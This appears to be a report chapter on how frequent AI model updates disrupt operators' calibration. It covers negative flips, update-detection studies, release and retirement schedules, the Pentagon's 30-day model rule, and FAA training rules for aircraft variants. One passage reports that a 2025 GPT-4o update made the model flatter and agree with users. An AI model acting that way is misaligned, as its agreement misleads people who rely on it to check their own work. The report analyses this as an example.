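Raising λ makes the update more compatible and eventually less accurate. For logistic regression, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and the loss grew steeply only as the developers pushed for more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because it also copied the old model's badly calibrated confidence.

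This method treats every case the old model got right the same way, whether operators accept the advice without looking or always check it. It also reduces the number of new errors without controlling where they fall. Twenty errors that all concern elderly patients do more damage at first than twenty scattered ones, because the doctor trusts the tool on those patients. But they are easier to learn because they follow a pattern. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) recommends weighing a model's accuracy against the mistakes people will make because its errors are hard to predict. Bansal argues that giving up a negligible amount of accuracy can often produce a larger gain in the team's results.

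### Language models that lose right answers

New versions of language models also get some questions wrong that the old versions got right, which researchers call *negative flips*. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports them in models that classify text, even after the slightest changes to how developers trained the new version. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% for some combinations of model and task, and more flips when the new version was only slightly better. This is a problem for operators, who are least likely to think they need to relearn a system after a minor update. *MUSCLE* also reports that training a small add-on for compatibility reduced the flips and kept most of the accuracy gain.

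*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured the share of right answers lost in five updates to openly available models. This share is one minus the compatibility score.

| Test | Smallest share lost | Largest share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 29.4% | 47.2% |
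| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 10.1% | 14.0% |

On the knowledge test, after one update, the system missed 29% of the questions that the old version had answered correctly. Overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so the average score barely reflected the change.

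But these models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, are far smaller than today's best models, and before the updates they answered fewer than half of the knowledge questions correctly. Some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and another version could easily get those questions wrong. The worst figure, 55.2%, comes from a model that had solved only 449 of 5,000 problems.

School mathematics is closer to the situation of an operator with a good tool. When Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, became Qwen2.5, its accuracy on 1,319 problems rose from about 82% to 91%. Sheng and Lu's counts imply the following:

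| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right (1,075) | 1,030 | 45 |
| Old version wrong (244) | 166 | 78 |

The compatibility score is 0.96, but 45 of the new version's 123 errors (37%) are on problems the old version got right. An operator who had memorised all of the old version's failures would accept those 45 wrong answers and needlessly doubt 166 right ones. The old failures would still be a good guide to where to check first, because the new version fails on 32% of the problems the old one failed on and only 4% of the rest.

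New errors would be easier to catch if they appeared mainly where the old version had been unsure, because operators might already be careful there. Sheng and Lu tested this by pairing a right answer that the update lost with one that it kept, and measuring how often the old version had been less confident about the lost one. On the broad knowledge test, it had been less confident about the lost answer 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On the programming tests, the range was 44% to 70%, often little better than the 50% expected by chance. An analyst who checks only the code the old version was unsure about would miss many of the new errors.

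Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three examples they report. Even where this works, it could make the tool harder to learn, because its answers would come from two versions with different error boundaries.

### Do people notice that the system has changed?

Operators can start relearning sooner if they know the system has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people could detect such a change. In the study, 252 people used face recognition to help them identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. Each participant searched for matches to eight photographs, and the researchers randomly assigned either a 2017 model or a 2021 model to each search. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as last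 time.

Participants were right 48.9% of the time about whether the model had changed. They reported a change in 57% of cases where there was one and 62% of cases where there wasn't, so they were, if anything, slightly less likely to report a change when it was real. This is surprising because the old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20, and the screen showed the number of candidates.

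Participants did rate the new model as more accurate (34 compared with 18 on a scale from −100 to 100), without knowing which model they were using. As in Holland and colleagues' experiment with changing aids, they seem to have sensed a difference in reliability without being able to say what had changed. However, the model could change again before they had time to get to know it. A person who had used one version for a year might notice more.

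Participants gained little from the better model. They found 63% of the correct matches on screen with the new model, compared with 56% with the old one. About 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model, although the new model's rankings were far more precise.

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a Civil War photo website that a new model was available and let them switch between the two for two weeks. Participants preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. But they disagreed about how the models differed. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Telling operators about an update makes them look for differences, but they won't necessarily identify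 the real ones from a few dozen cases without reliable outcome feedback.

Updates can also change the reasons a system gives for its advice. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, asked 361 people to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous, with help from an AI that highlighted the two features that had most influenced its answer. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. For the next 15, all participants got the same recommendations, but some saw explanations similar to the earlier ones and others saw very different ones. People noticed the difference, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed the AI's recommendations.

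That result is only partly reassuring, because just 98 of the 361 participants could correctly answer all three questions about how the first version worked. Most had only a partial mental model for the update to disrupt. Among those 98, the more someone thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they thought the new version was, though nobody had told them whether the AI's answers were right. In a second experiment, about loans, participants had more prior knowledge. Their stated trust rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed, but again their reliance didn't reliably change.

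If operators take visible change as a sign of improvement, they may relax just after an update, when they know least about the new version's errors.

### Two changes to ChatGPT

Two of OpenAI's updates in 2025 show how this can happen to many people at once. On 25 April, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which made it much more likely to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said afterwards that its standard evaluations had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

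A change like this matters to anyone who uses a model to check their own work. Suppose an analyst's conclusions are right 80% of the time, and the model endorses 90% of her right conclusions and 30% of her wrong ones. Its endorsement then raises the chance that she is right to 92% (0.72 out of 0.72 + 0.06). If an update makes the model endorse 98% of her right conclusions and 80% of her wrong ones, the figure drops to 83%, barely above the 80% she started with. She couldn't tell from the screen that an endorsement is now weaker evidence, because the model has the same name and she would find its more frequent agreement pleasant.

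On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Many of those who complained missed the old model's manner rather than its accuracy, so the protest is poor evidence about calibration. Others had built their work around particular models and lost them immediately. Developers using OpenAI's API kept access to the older models.

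GPT-5 was also harder to learn as a single system, because ChatGPT now switched automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. The switch broke for several hours on the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Some users therefore formed their first impression from a fault that OpenAI soon fixed. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, five early errors lowered people's bets for the rest of the session.

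### When is a better model worth relearning?

An operator can benefit from a system that is rarely wrong without being calibrated to it. In 1,000 predictions, the 95% accurate readmission classifier makes 50 errors and the 98% accurate one makes 20. If the new version's errors are all new to a doctor and she catches none of them, she lets 20 through. That is still fewer than she let through with the old version, unless she was catching at least 60% of its errors.

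That assumes she gets the answer right herself whenever she overrides the tool. If she instead rejects its advice out of habit in the cases she used to catch, she adds 50 × s errors, and the new version is better only if she had been catching fewer than 30%. Clinicians at Penda avoided harmful advice in about 42% of the visits where reviewers found it, which is between these two figures. An incompatible update of this size could therefore help or hurt operators like them, depending on whether they rethink the case when they override or do it out of habit.

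The size of the improvement matters greatly. If the new classifier were 96% accurate, with 40 errors instead of 20, the first threshold would fall from 60% to 20%. Operators who know their tool well therefore have the most to lose from small updates that change where the tool makes errors. Those who mostly accept its recommendations have little knowledge to lose, and almost any gain in accuracy helps them.

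Some of what operators learn stays useful after an update. Anthropic found that people with at least six months' experience had more success with Claude, even though the models had changed since they joined. This is consistent with skills carrying over, but differences between the people could also explain it. The skills most likely to carry over are those that don't depend on where a particular version fails, such as asking for sources, rerunning a calculation or knowing what is normal in one's own workplace. For example, the security analysts who recognised harmless network tunnels could still do so whichever model wrote the draft.

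Mohanty and colleagues' results also offer some support for this. Participants could compare two faces themselves, and they picked correct matches about equally often with either model. Where an operator can easily check an answer, it matters less which version produced it. A doctor deciding whether a patient will be back within 30 days has nothing comparable to look at. She depends on remembering which kinds of patient the tool gets right, and an incompatible update invalidates that knowledge.

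Bansal and colleagues' experiment tests only that kind of knowledge. Its workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so it is a good model of using a tool whose advice is hard to verify, but it probably exaggerates the harm an update does to a programmer who can run the code.

Keeping the old version doesn't always protect what operators know, either. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses updates alongside *dataset shift*, in which the cases a model handles come to differ from its training data. If a hospital starts admitting sicker patients, a classifier can become less reliable even if no one changes it. A doctor who uses it then has to relearn when to trust it, while everyone believes the tool is the same. An update that restored its old accuracy on her patients might preserve more of what she has learned than leaving it alone would.

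An incompatible update is easiest to justify when it removes most of the errors, operators can check the output, and the version stays in use long enough for the benefit to outweigh the relearning. A doctor who handles 40 cases a day and needs 560 cases to see 11 of the new version's errors would take 14 working days if she learned every outcome immediately, and 70 if she learned one in five. At the slower rate, a developer who replaced the tool every three months would keep her relearning it almost permanently, because each new version would arrive when she had only begun to understand the last.

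## How often are AI systems replaced, and does that leave time to learn them?

Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each updated a main line of language models about every ten weeks. An operator's tool may change more or less often than that, because her employer and its software suppliers usually decide when she moves to a new version.

### A new version every ten weeks

OpenAI's *Changelog* gives the date of every release on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Google publishes similar notes for its Gemini models, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the most recent ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date each current Claude model might retire, one year after its release. The changelog's latest entries predate GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked it by 17 November,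 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

| Line of models | Versions | Median interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main GPT models | 4.5 (Feb 2025), 4.1 (Apr), 5 (Aug), 5.1 (Nov), 5.2 (Dec), 5.4 (Mar 2026), 5.5 (Apr), 5.6 (Jul), 6 Astra (Sep), 6.2 Astra (Nov) | About 10 weeks |
| Claude Opus | 4 (May 2025), 4.1 (Aug), 4.5 (Nov), 4.6 (Feb 2026), 4.7 (Apr), 4.8 (May), 5 (Jul), 5.5 (Sep) | 10 weeks |
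| Gemini Flash and its successor | 2.0 (Feb 2025), 2.5 (Jun), 3 preview (Dec), 3.5 (May 2026), 3.6 (Jul), 3.7 (Aug), 3.8 (Sep), 4 Hydrogen (Nov) | 10 weeks |
| Google's larger Gemini models | 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025), 3 Pro preview (Nov), 3.1 Pro preview (Feb 2026), 4 Argon (Oct), 4 Carbon (Nov) | 18 weeks |

Releases were very irregular, which the medians don't show. Google went six months without a new Flash model in 2025, then released three within 43 days in the summer of 2026. Counting all of a company's models can also overstate how often operators have to relearn a system. Anthropic released twelve Claude models between February and November 2026, not counting its Mythos models, but an operator who uses Opus doesn't need to relearn anything when a new Haiku comes out.

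### How long a fixed version lasts

A company that builds a tool on an API can usually choose a fixed model version and keep using it until the developer retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a main model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and Google has recently given much less.

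| Version | Released | Withdrawn or replaced | Time available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
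| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks | None in the release notes |

A customer who wants stability can often keep one version for a year or more, but can't count on it. On 18 September, Google told users that it would keep serving its 2.5 models until further notice. Forty-five days later, it announced that it would stop serving 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

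How a provider retires a model also matters to operators. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so somebody has to choose a replacement and has a reason to tell the staff. Google instead sends requests for the old model to a newer one. It assures developers that software built on Argon will keep working when Carbon replaces it, but warns that Carbon may cost more and respond more slowly. The tool looks the same to the operator and answers as usual, but it may now make different errors.

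Some cloud platforms keep models longer. Microsoft keeps the main OpenAI models on its Azure cloud for at least 12 months and gives existing customers another six. Google Cloud retired each of the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after its release.

Staying on a fixed version means fewer but larger changes. A hospital that used Claude Opus 4.1 for its full year and then took Anthropic's recommended replacement would have gone straight to Opus 4.8, skipping three versions. Its doctors would have relearned the tool once instead of four times. The larger change might have shifted more errors to new cases, but it would probably also have eliminated more of them. Bansal and colleagues tested only a single update, so their experiment can't show whether one big change is easier to relearn than several small ones.

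### When the operator's own tool changes

A cloud platform, a software vendor and an employer may all sit between the developer and the operator, and each can change the version on its own schedule. Retell AI (2026), which sells AI phone agents, moved its customers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model on 25 May 2026, six months before Google did. In an extreme case, Pioneer, which hosts other developers' models, announced in its *Changelog* on 11 August that it would stop serving several of them three days later. They included Claude Opus 4.8, which was eleven weeks old and which Anthropic will keep available until at least May 2027.

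Other platforms can retire a model later than its developer does. Snowflake dropped Claude Sonnet 3.5 from its data platform in March 2026, five months after Anthropic retired it, according to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*.

People who use a developer's own chatbot have the least control over when their model is replaced. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (ypyl, 2026) reported on 31 January that both models would leave ChatGPT's menu on 13 February. API customers could keep using them for another eleven months. OpenAI also offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that always points to the latest model in ChatGPT. The model behind that name changed four times between 5 May and 7 October 2026, or about every five and a half weeks.

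A model can change even when its version name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had made it worse at understanding images. The company advised customers who used images to rerun their tests. An analyst who had learned in those three days not to trust the model with charts would have been right, but that lesson may no longer have held after the fix. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol four days after the fix.

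Vendors also adjust the instructions, filters and alert thresholds that surround a model, as Penda did with its red alerts in February 2025. If a vendor changes the model once a year, the instructions every three months and a filter every month, the operator's tool changes 17 times a year, or about every three weeks. Most of these changes may hardly affect where the tool fails, but the operator can't tell which ones do unless someone tests them and tells her the results. OpenAI and Anthropic email model retirement notices to their API customers. A clinician who uses another company's software learns of a retirement only if that company passes the notice on.

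### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

Driver-assistance software has changed less often than language models. Tesla released versions 12, 13 and 14 of its Full Self-Driving software in early 2024, late 2024 and October 2025, with many smaller updates in between. It sends these to cars over the air. In December 2023, Tesla used the same method to add alerts to Autopilot in about two million US cars, so a driver could find the system slightly changed overnight.

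Aircraft change more slowly. Airlines load new navigation data every 28 days, but the software that controls the aircraft often stays the same for years. After two crashes, US regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020 while Boeing changed the flight-control software and the regulators reviewed the changes. Urgent fixes can be faster. In November 2025, Airbus had airlines change flight-control software on thousands of A320-family jets within days, but most of them went back to the previous version, which pilots had already flown.

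It is harder to say how long a version of a medical AI device stays in use. The US Food and Drug Administration lists the date it authorised each AI device, but manufacturers can make some changes without a new application, and hospitals don't all install updates at once. Calculating how long a radiologist works with one version would therefore require the hospital's own record of what it installed and when.

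### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

The US military has made fast replacement a goal. In a memo dated 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department, which he heads and which now calls itself the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The memo sets up seven projects, ranging from AI agents for battle management to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the department's three million staff. Each project must show its progress to senior officials every month, and its users must give a first demonstration within six months.

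Under the heading "AI Model Parity", Hegseth writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He tells its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The department must also be able to update models quickly at every level of command. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, its advice to contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects that contract awards may come to depend more on how often a vendor updates its product.

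The same memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must remove. It creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo sets deadlines for sharing data, hiring specialists and writing contract terms, but no minimum time for operators to learn a new version. It also calls for feedback from the field within days, which could help operators calibrate if the department shared the results with them as well as with developers.

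The 30-day limit on delay matters because it discourages the department from skipping releases. An agency that needs a year to approve a model will skip several versions, and its staff will use the approved one for a long time. The limit doesn't by itself make models change more often. If a vendor releases a model every ten weeks and each one reaches soldiers 30 days later, soldiers still get a new model every ten weeks. The memo doesn't require the department to remove older models, so it could offer old and new ones together, but Hegseth clearly doesn't want staff to keep using the old ones.

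Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* calls the rule a sharp break from the days when Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reports that Microsoft spent those 18 months building the whole system, and that work began in 2022, before GPT-4 was public. The service went live in early May 2024, less than 14 months after GPT-4's public release in March 2023. Intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it, and DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reports that Microsoft wouldn't predict when they would finish. The delay between GPT-4's public release and analysts' use of it for secret work was therefore longer than the delay to launch, and could have been more or less than 18 months.

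The department has not matched the 30-day pace in adding new vendors. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported in June that the company expected to start in early July. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. In the nearly seven months between the announcement and the launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to the public, and it released GPT-6 Astra three days after ChatGPT arrived on the platform. Updating an approved vendor's model may well be quicker, so this first delay is a poor guide to later ones.

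Staff have had little time to learn any of these models. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that people in one Army office wondered if the sudden pop-up announcing it on their computers was a cyberattack. Hegseth told everyone to "log in, learn it" and use it in their work immediately. About 800,000 people had used the platform by early January, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the total at nearly 1.7 million in July, so about half of them had less than six months' experience with it.

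Some staff may also lose a tool for reasons unrelated to its performance. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in February 2026, after Anthropic and the department fell out over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology by the end of September. A judge ruled in August that the department had acted unlawfully in labelling the company a supply-chain risk. An analyst who had spent a year learning where Claude fails would have to learn another company's model, and less of her knowledge would probably carry over than if she had moved to a newer Claude.

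Defenders of the strategy think waiting is the bigger danger. GovCIO Media quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, as saying that speed decides who wins in the AI era and that the department has historically not used AI to its full potential. The defenders' case is good when a new model is much more accurate than the old one, or when staff can easily check its work. Much of the military's use of ChatGPT will probably be like this, because most of the department's work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork for personnel, supplies and contracts.

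Critics have mostly questioned whether the rule will change much. Forecast International notes that many of the projects resemble existing ones and that staff will largely decide how to use the models. Konrad Defense, a defence website, argues that getting models onto a network quickly doesn't mean they will be used well, and its main concern is data that the models can't read. Neither discusses how long operators need to learn a new version. Learning time matters most for the battle-management project, which covers everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Its operators may get as little feedback as Patriot crews did, and if they miss a change in where the system fails, people could die.

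### How much of a version's life goes on learning it

Suppose an operator needs two months to calibrate to a tool. If each version lasts a year, she spends a sixth of that time learning it, but if each lasts three months, she spends two thirds of the time learning and has one month to use what she knows.

This assumes that she starts from nothing each time. If a share c of what she has learned stays useful after an update, then the share of each version's life that she spends learning is

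(1 − c) × calibration time / version lifetime.

For a calibration time of two months:

| Version lifetime | Nothing carries over | Half carries over | Three quarters carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 months | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 weeks | 87% | 43% | 22% |
| 8 weeks (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | Never finishes | 54% | 27% |

Whether operators have time to learn a tool depends as much on c, the share of their knowledge that survives an update, as on how often the tool changes. An operator who keeps three quarters of her knowledge through each quarterly update is as well off as one who has to start again after a single yearly update. But c is hard to measure and varies between updates. When Alibaba's Qwen2 became Qwen2.5, 63% of the new version's errors in school mathematics were on problems the old version had also got wrong. That is a generous estimate of what a user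 would keep, because few users would have known all the old errors. In Bansal and colleagues' example of a readmission classifier, none of the doctor's knowledge about errors carries over.

Experience with an old version can make a new one harder to learn. Suppose an operator learned a tool in two months, but her old habits mislead her so badly that she needs two and a half months to relearn it after an update. If the new version is replaced after three months, she will have been relearning the tool for 83% of that time.

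Two months is only an illustration, since none of the studies of clinicians, analysts and soldiers followed individuals until they were calibrated. The table below compares the time operators need just to see enough cases with how long each version lasts. A ratio above 1 means that the version changes before they have seen enough.

| Operator and experience needed | Time needed | Ratio for a one-year version | Ratio for a ten-week version |
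|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with 40 patients a day who learns one outcome in five: 150 checked cases | 4 weeks | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| The same doctor: 150 checked cases in a group that makes up 5% of her patients | 75 weeks | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Penda clinician: 25 bad red alerts | 41 weeks | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| University security analyst: 150 tickets at the heaviest user's pace | 32 weeks | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Driver who makes two trips a day: 150 trips | 11 weeks | 0.2 | 1.1 |

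The doctor has time to learn how reliable the tool is on average, even if it changes every ten weeks. Learning how reliable it is for an uncommon kind of patient takes her 75 weeks, which is too long even if the tool changes only once a year. If she learned every outcome instead of one in five, it would take 15 weeks. That would help her more than making each version last four times as long.

The driver's figure is the most misleading, because 150 trips without a failure rule out only failure rates above 2% per trip, and a driver-assistance system that failed dangerously that often would be unusable. To rule out a rate of one dangerous failure per 1,000 trips, the driver would need 3,000 trips without one, which would take about four years. At its recent pace, Tesla would replace the software several times in that period. Drivers therefore have time to learn a version's everyday quirks, but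 not to learn its rare dangerous failures from their own experience.

Pilots have a similar problem with rare failures, but their software usually stays the same long enough that what one crew discovers is still true when another crew hears about it. The Army often moved Patriot crews to other jobs before they became proficient, and these crews would have even less time to learn their system if its software changed every ten weeks.

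Operators get useful work done while they are still learning, and these ratios don't measure how much harm their mistakes do in the meantime. A high ratio matters less to a programmer who can test every answer than to a doctor who can't check the advice she gets.

### Delays in late 2026

Developers have recently delayed some releases, though not to give operators more time. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that the company had dropped it because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so people who used the first Astra had about ten weeks with it before a new version came out, rather than four to eight.

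On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves the filters that block misuse. The pause in releases gives people who use Claude more time with the current version. The training delay will give them more only if it also delays the next release.

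If delays like these regularly lengthened the interval between versions from ten weeks to sixteen, an operator who needed two months to learn each version would spend 54% of that version's life learning it, instead of 87%. A single six-week delay gives her that extra time only once. OpenAI (2026) writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, so the effect could last longer for its models. But operators can't practise on a model before its release, so any extra time they get is with the version they already have.

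## What do certification and training rules require when a system changes?

Rules can protect an operator's learning time by requiring training before she uses a system and by limiting what she may do with it until she has some experience. These protections help after an update only if the update triggers them again. US airline rules come closest to ensuring this, though they failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The rules for medical AI, autonomous weapons and high-risk AI in Europe cover retesting a changed system in much more detail than retraining the people who use it.

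### A hundred hours on a new type

To captain an airliner, a pilot needs a *type rating*, a permanent endorsement on her licence showing that she has trained and passed a test on that type of aircraft. One type can include many versions. The B-737 rating covers every version from the 737-100, which first flew in 1967, to the 737 MAX.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, also requires pilots to gain experience in the months after they pass the test. The FAA's *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995) introduced most of these rules. A captain new to a type of jet must first fly 25 hours with passengers or cargo under the supervision of a check pilot. Both captains and first officers must then reach 100 hours of airline flying on the type within 120 days of qualifying. The FAA calls this *consolidation*, which means becoming more proficient in new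 skills through practice.

At least one of the two pilots on a flight must have 75 hours on the type, so an airline can't pair two newcomers. While a first officer has fewer than 100 hours, the captain must usually make the takeoffs and landings in difficult conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) lists these conditions, which include poor visibility, a wet or snowy runway, a crosswind above 15 knots and reports of windshear.

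The FAA gave two accidents as its main reasons. In 1987, a Continental Airlines DC-9 crashed on takeoff in Denver. The captain was an experienced pilot but had flown the DC-9 very little. The first officer, who was at the controls, also had little experience on it and hadn't flown for 24 days. In 1989, a USAir 737 crashed in New York while the first officer, who hadn't flown for 39 days, was making their first unsupervised airline takeoff in a 737. The captain had only 138 hours in command of airliners.

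Airline schedules made such pairings more likely. Senior pilots chose the best flights, while newly qualified ones often went into a reserve pool and waited days or weeks to fly, so their new skills could fade before they used them. The FAA also noted that manufacturers were selling more variations of each aircraft type, with different automation for pilots to learn.

An airline can extend the 120 days to 150 if the pilot takes refresher training or a check pilot watches her fly and finds her still proficient. One check pilot refused to approve an extension because he had last flown with the pilot more than two months earlier. The FAA (2018) agreed that the observation has to come near the end of the 120 days, since an earlier one can't show what the pilot has retained. It added that if she doesn't reach 100 hours in the time allowed, her count restarts at zero.

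The numbers are a compromise. A committee of government and industry representatives recommended the 100 hours, and the FAA defended the figure by citing accidents and schedules rather than measurements of how fast pilots learn. Several airline groups thought 75 hours was enough for consolidation. The pilots' union and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 100 hours for pairing as well. Even supporters of the 75-hour pairing limit conceded it might be arbitrary.

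Hours are also a crude measure of experience. A pilot who flies ten-hour flights can finish consolidation in ten flights, while a pilot on 75-minute flights needs 80. If each shares the landings equally with a colleague, the long-haul pilot makes five and the short-haul pilot makes 40. United Airlines and the airlines' trade association asked the FAA to give short-haul pilots credit for their extra takeoffs and landings. The FAA refused because it wanted every pilot to have substantial time in ordinary service.

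Still, the rule gives pilots time to consolidate their skills on an aircraft they may fly for years, and few users of AI have that kind of time with one system. The FAA expected an average pilot to fly 60 to 70 hours a month, and at that rate consolidation takes about six or seven weeks. If a developer replaced a language model after ten weeks, its users would have had it for less than the 120 days that the rule allows for consolidation.

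The FAA can waive the 100 hours and the pairing limit when an airline buys an aircraft type it has never flown, because the airline may have nobody with enough experience. Boeing wanted to be able to keep lending its own pilots to such airlines. Every user of a newly released AI model is in a similar position, and the developer's staff may be the only people who have used it for long.

### When the aircraft changes but the type doesn't

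Pilots don't have to repeat consolidation for variations within a type, so a pilot with 100 hours on one version of the 737 doesn't need another 100 on a different version, however much the automation has changed. The pilots' union objected in its comments on the FAA's 1993 proposal for the rule that aircraft with a common type rating can differ substantially. The union was arguing against letting first officers skip consolidation when they become captains, and the FAA addressed only those promotions in its reply.

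Airlines must give pilots *differences training*, limited to what separates a new variation of an aircraft from the one they already fly. The eCFR's *Subpart N—Training Program*, which contains the current US rules, requires this training to cover everything in the initial course except what the FAA finds unnecessary. Airlines must also train crews on modifications to aircraft they already fly.

A board of FAA specialists decides how much training a difference needs. The manufacturer proposes a training level, and pilots chosen by the board try out the training and fly the aircraft or a simulator. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes five levels. The examples below come from the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) on the 737.

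| Level | Minimum training | Example from the 737 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a notice or a revised manual page | Nose landing gear 8 inches longer |
| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | Relocated autobrake switch |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces one system | A new flight management computer in the 737-200 |
| D | Practice on a device that can fly whole manoeuvres | New flat-panel displays in some 737-300s |
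| E | A high-grade full flight simulator, or the aircraft | The special training now required for the 737 MAX |

Versions with the same design approval share a type rating if their differences need no more than Level D. Level E can lead to a separate rating, which brings a new 100 hours, so manufacturers have a strong reason to keep the level low.

The FAA allows Level A training only when safety wouldn't suffer if a pilot skipped or forgot the notice. Most AI updates wouldn't meet that condition. A developer that emails its customers about a new model, or mentions it in the release notes, is giving them Level A training.

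The board can also recommend supervised flights after the training. Pilots who move from the older 737 Classic to a 737 Next Generation with a newer display layout need at least 12 hours of computer lessons, six hours on a training device and then supervised airline flying. So the US system can require new experience for a change within an aircraft type if the board knows about the change and thinks it matters.

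### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than the 737 Next Generation, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, so a false reading of a steep angle from that sensor would make it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots disabled it.

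Boeing decided how much training 737 MAX pilots would need long before the FAA did. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX quotes a September 2013 Boeing presentation whose ground rules capped training at Level B for pilots of the 737 Next Generation. In July 2014, Boeing announced that those pilots wouldn't need a simulator course. The FAA provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

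Simulator training would have been a serious obstacle for airlines. Southwest had nearly 10,000 pilots and three MAX simulators in January 2020. If pilots trained in pairs for four hours and each simulator ran 20 hours a day, training them all would have taken eleven months.

To keep the training at Level B, Boeing had to persuade the FAA that little had changed. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote in 2014 that an FAA briefing should emphasise how similarly the two aircraft handled. Boeing also presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions. It later gave MCAS more power but didn't update its certification plans to reflect this. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* notes that the crew manuals didn't disclose MCAS.

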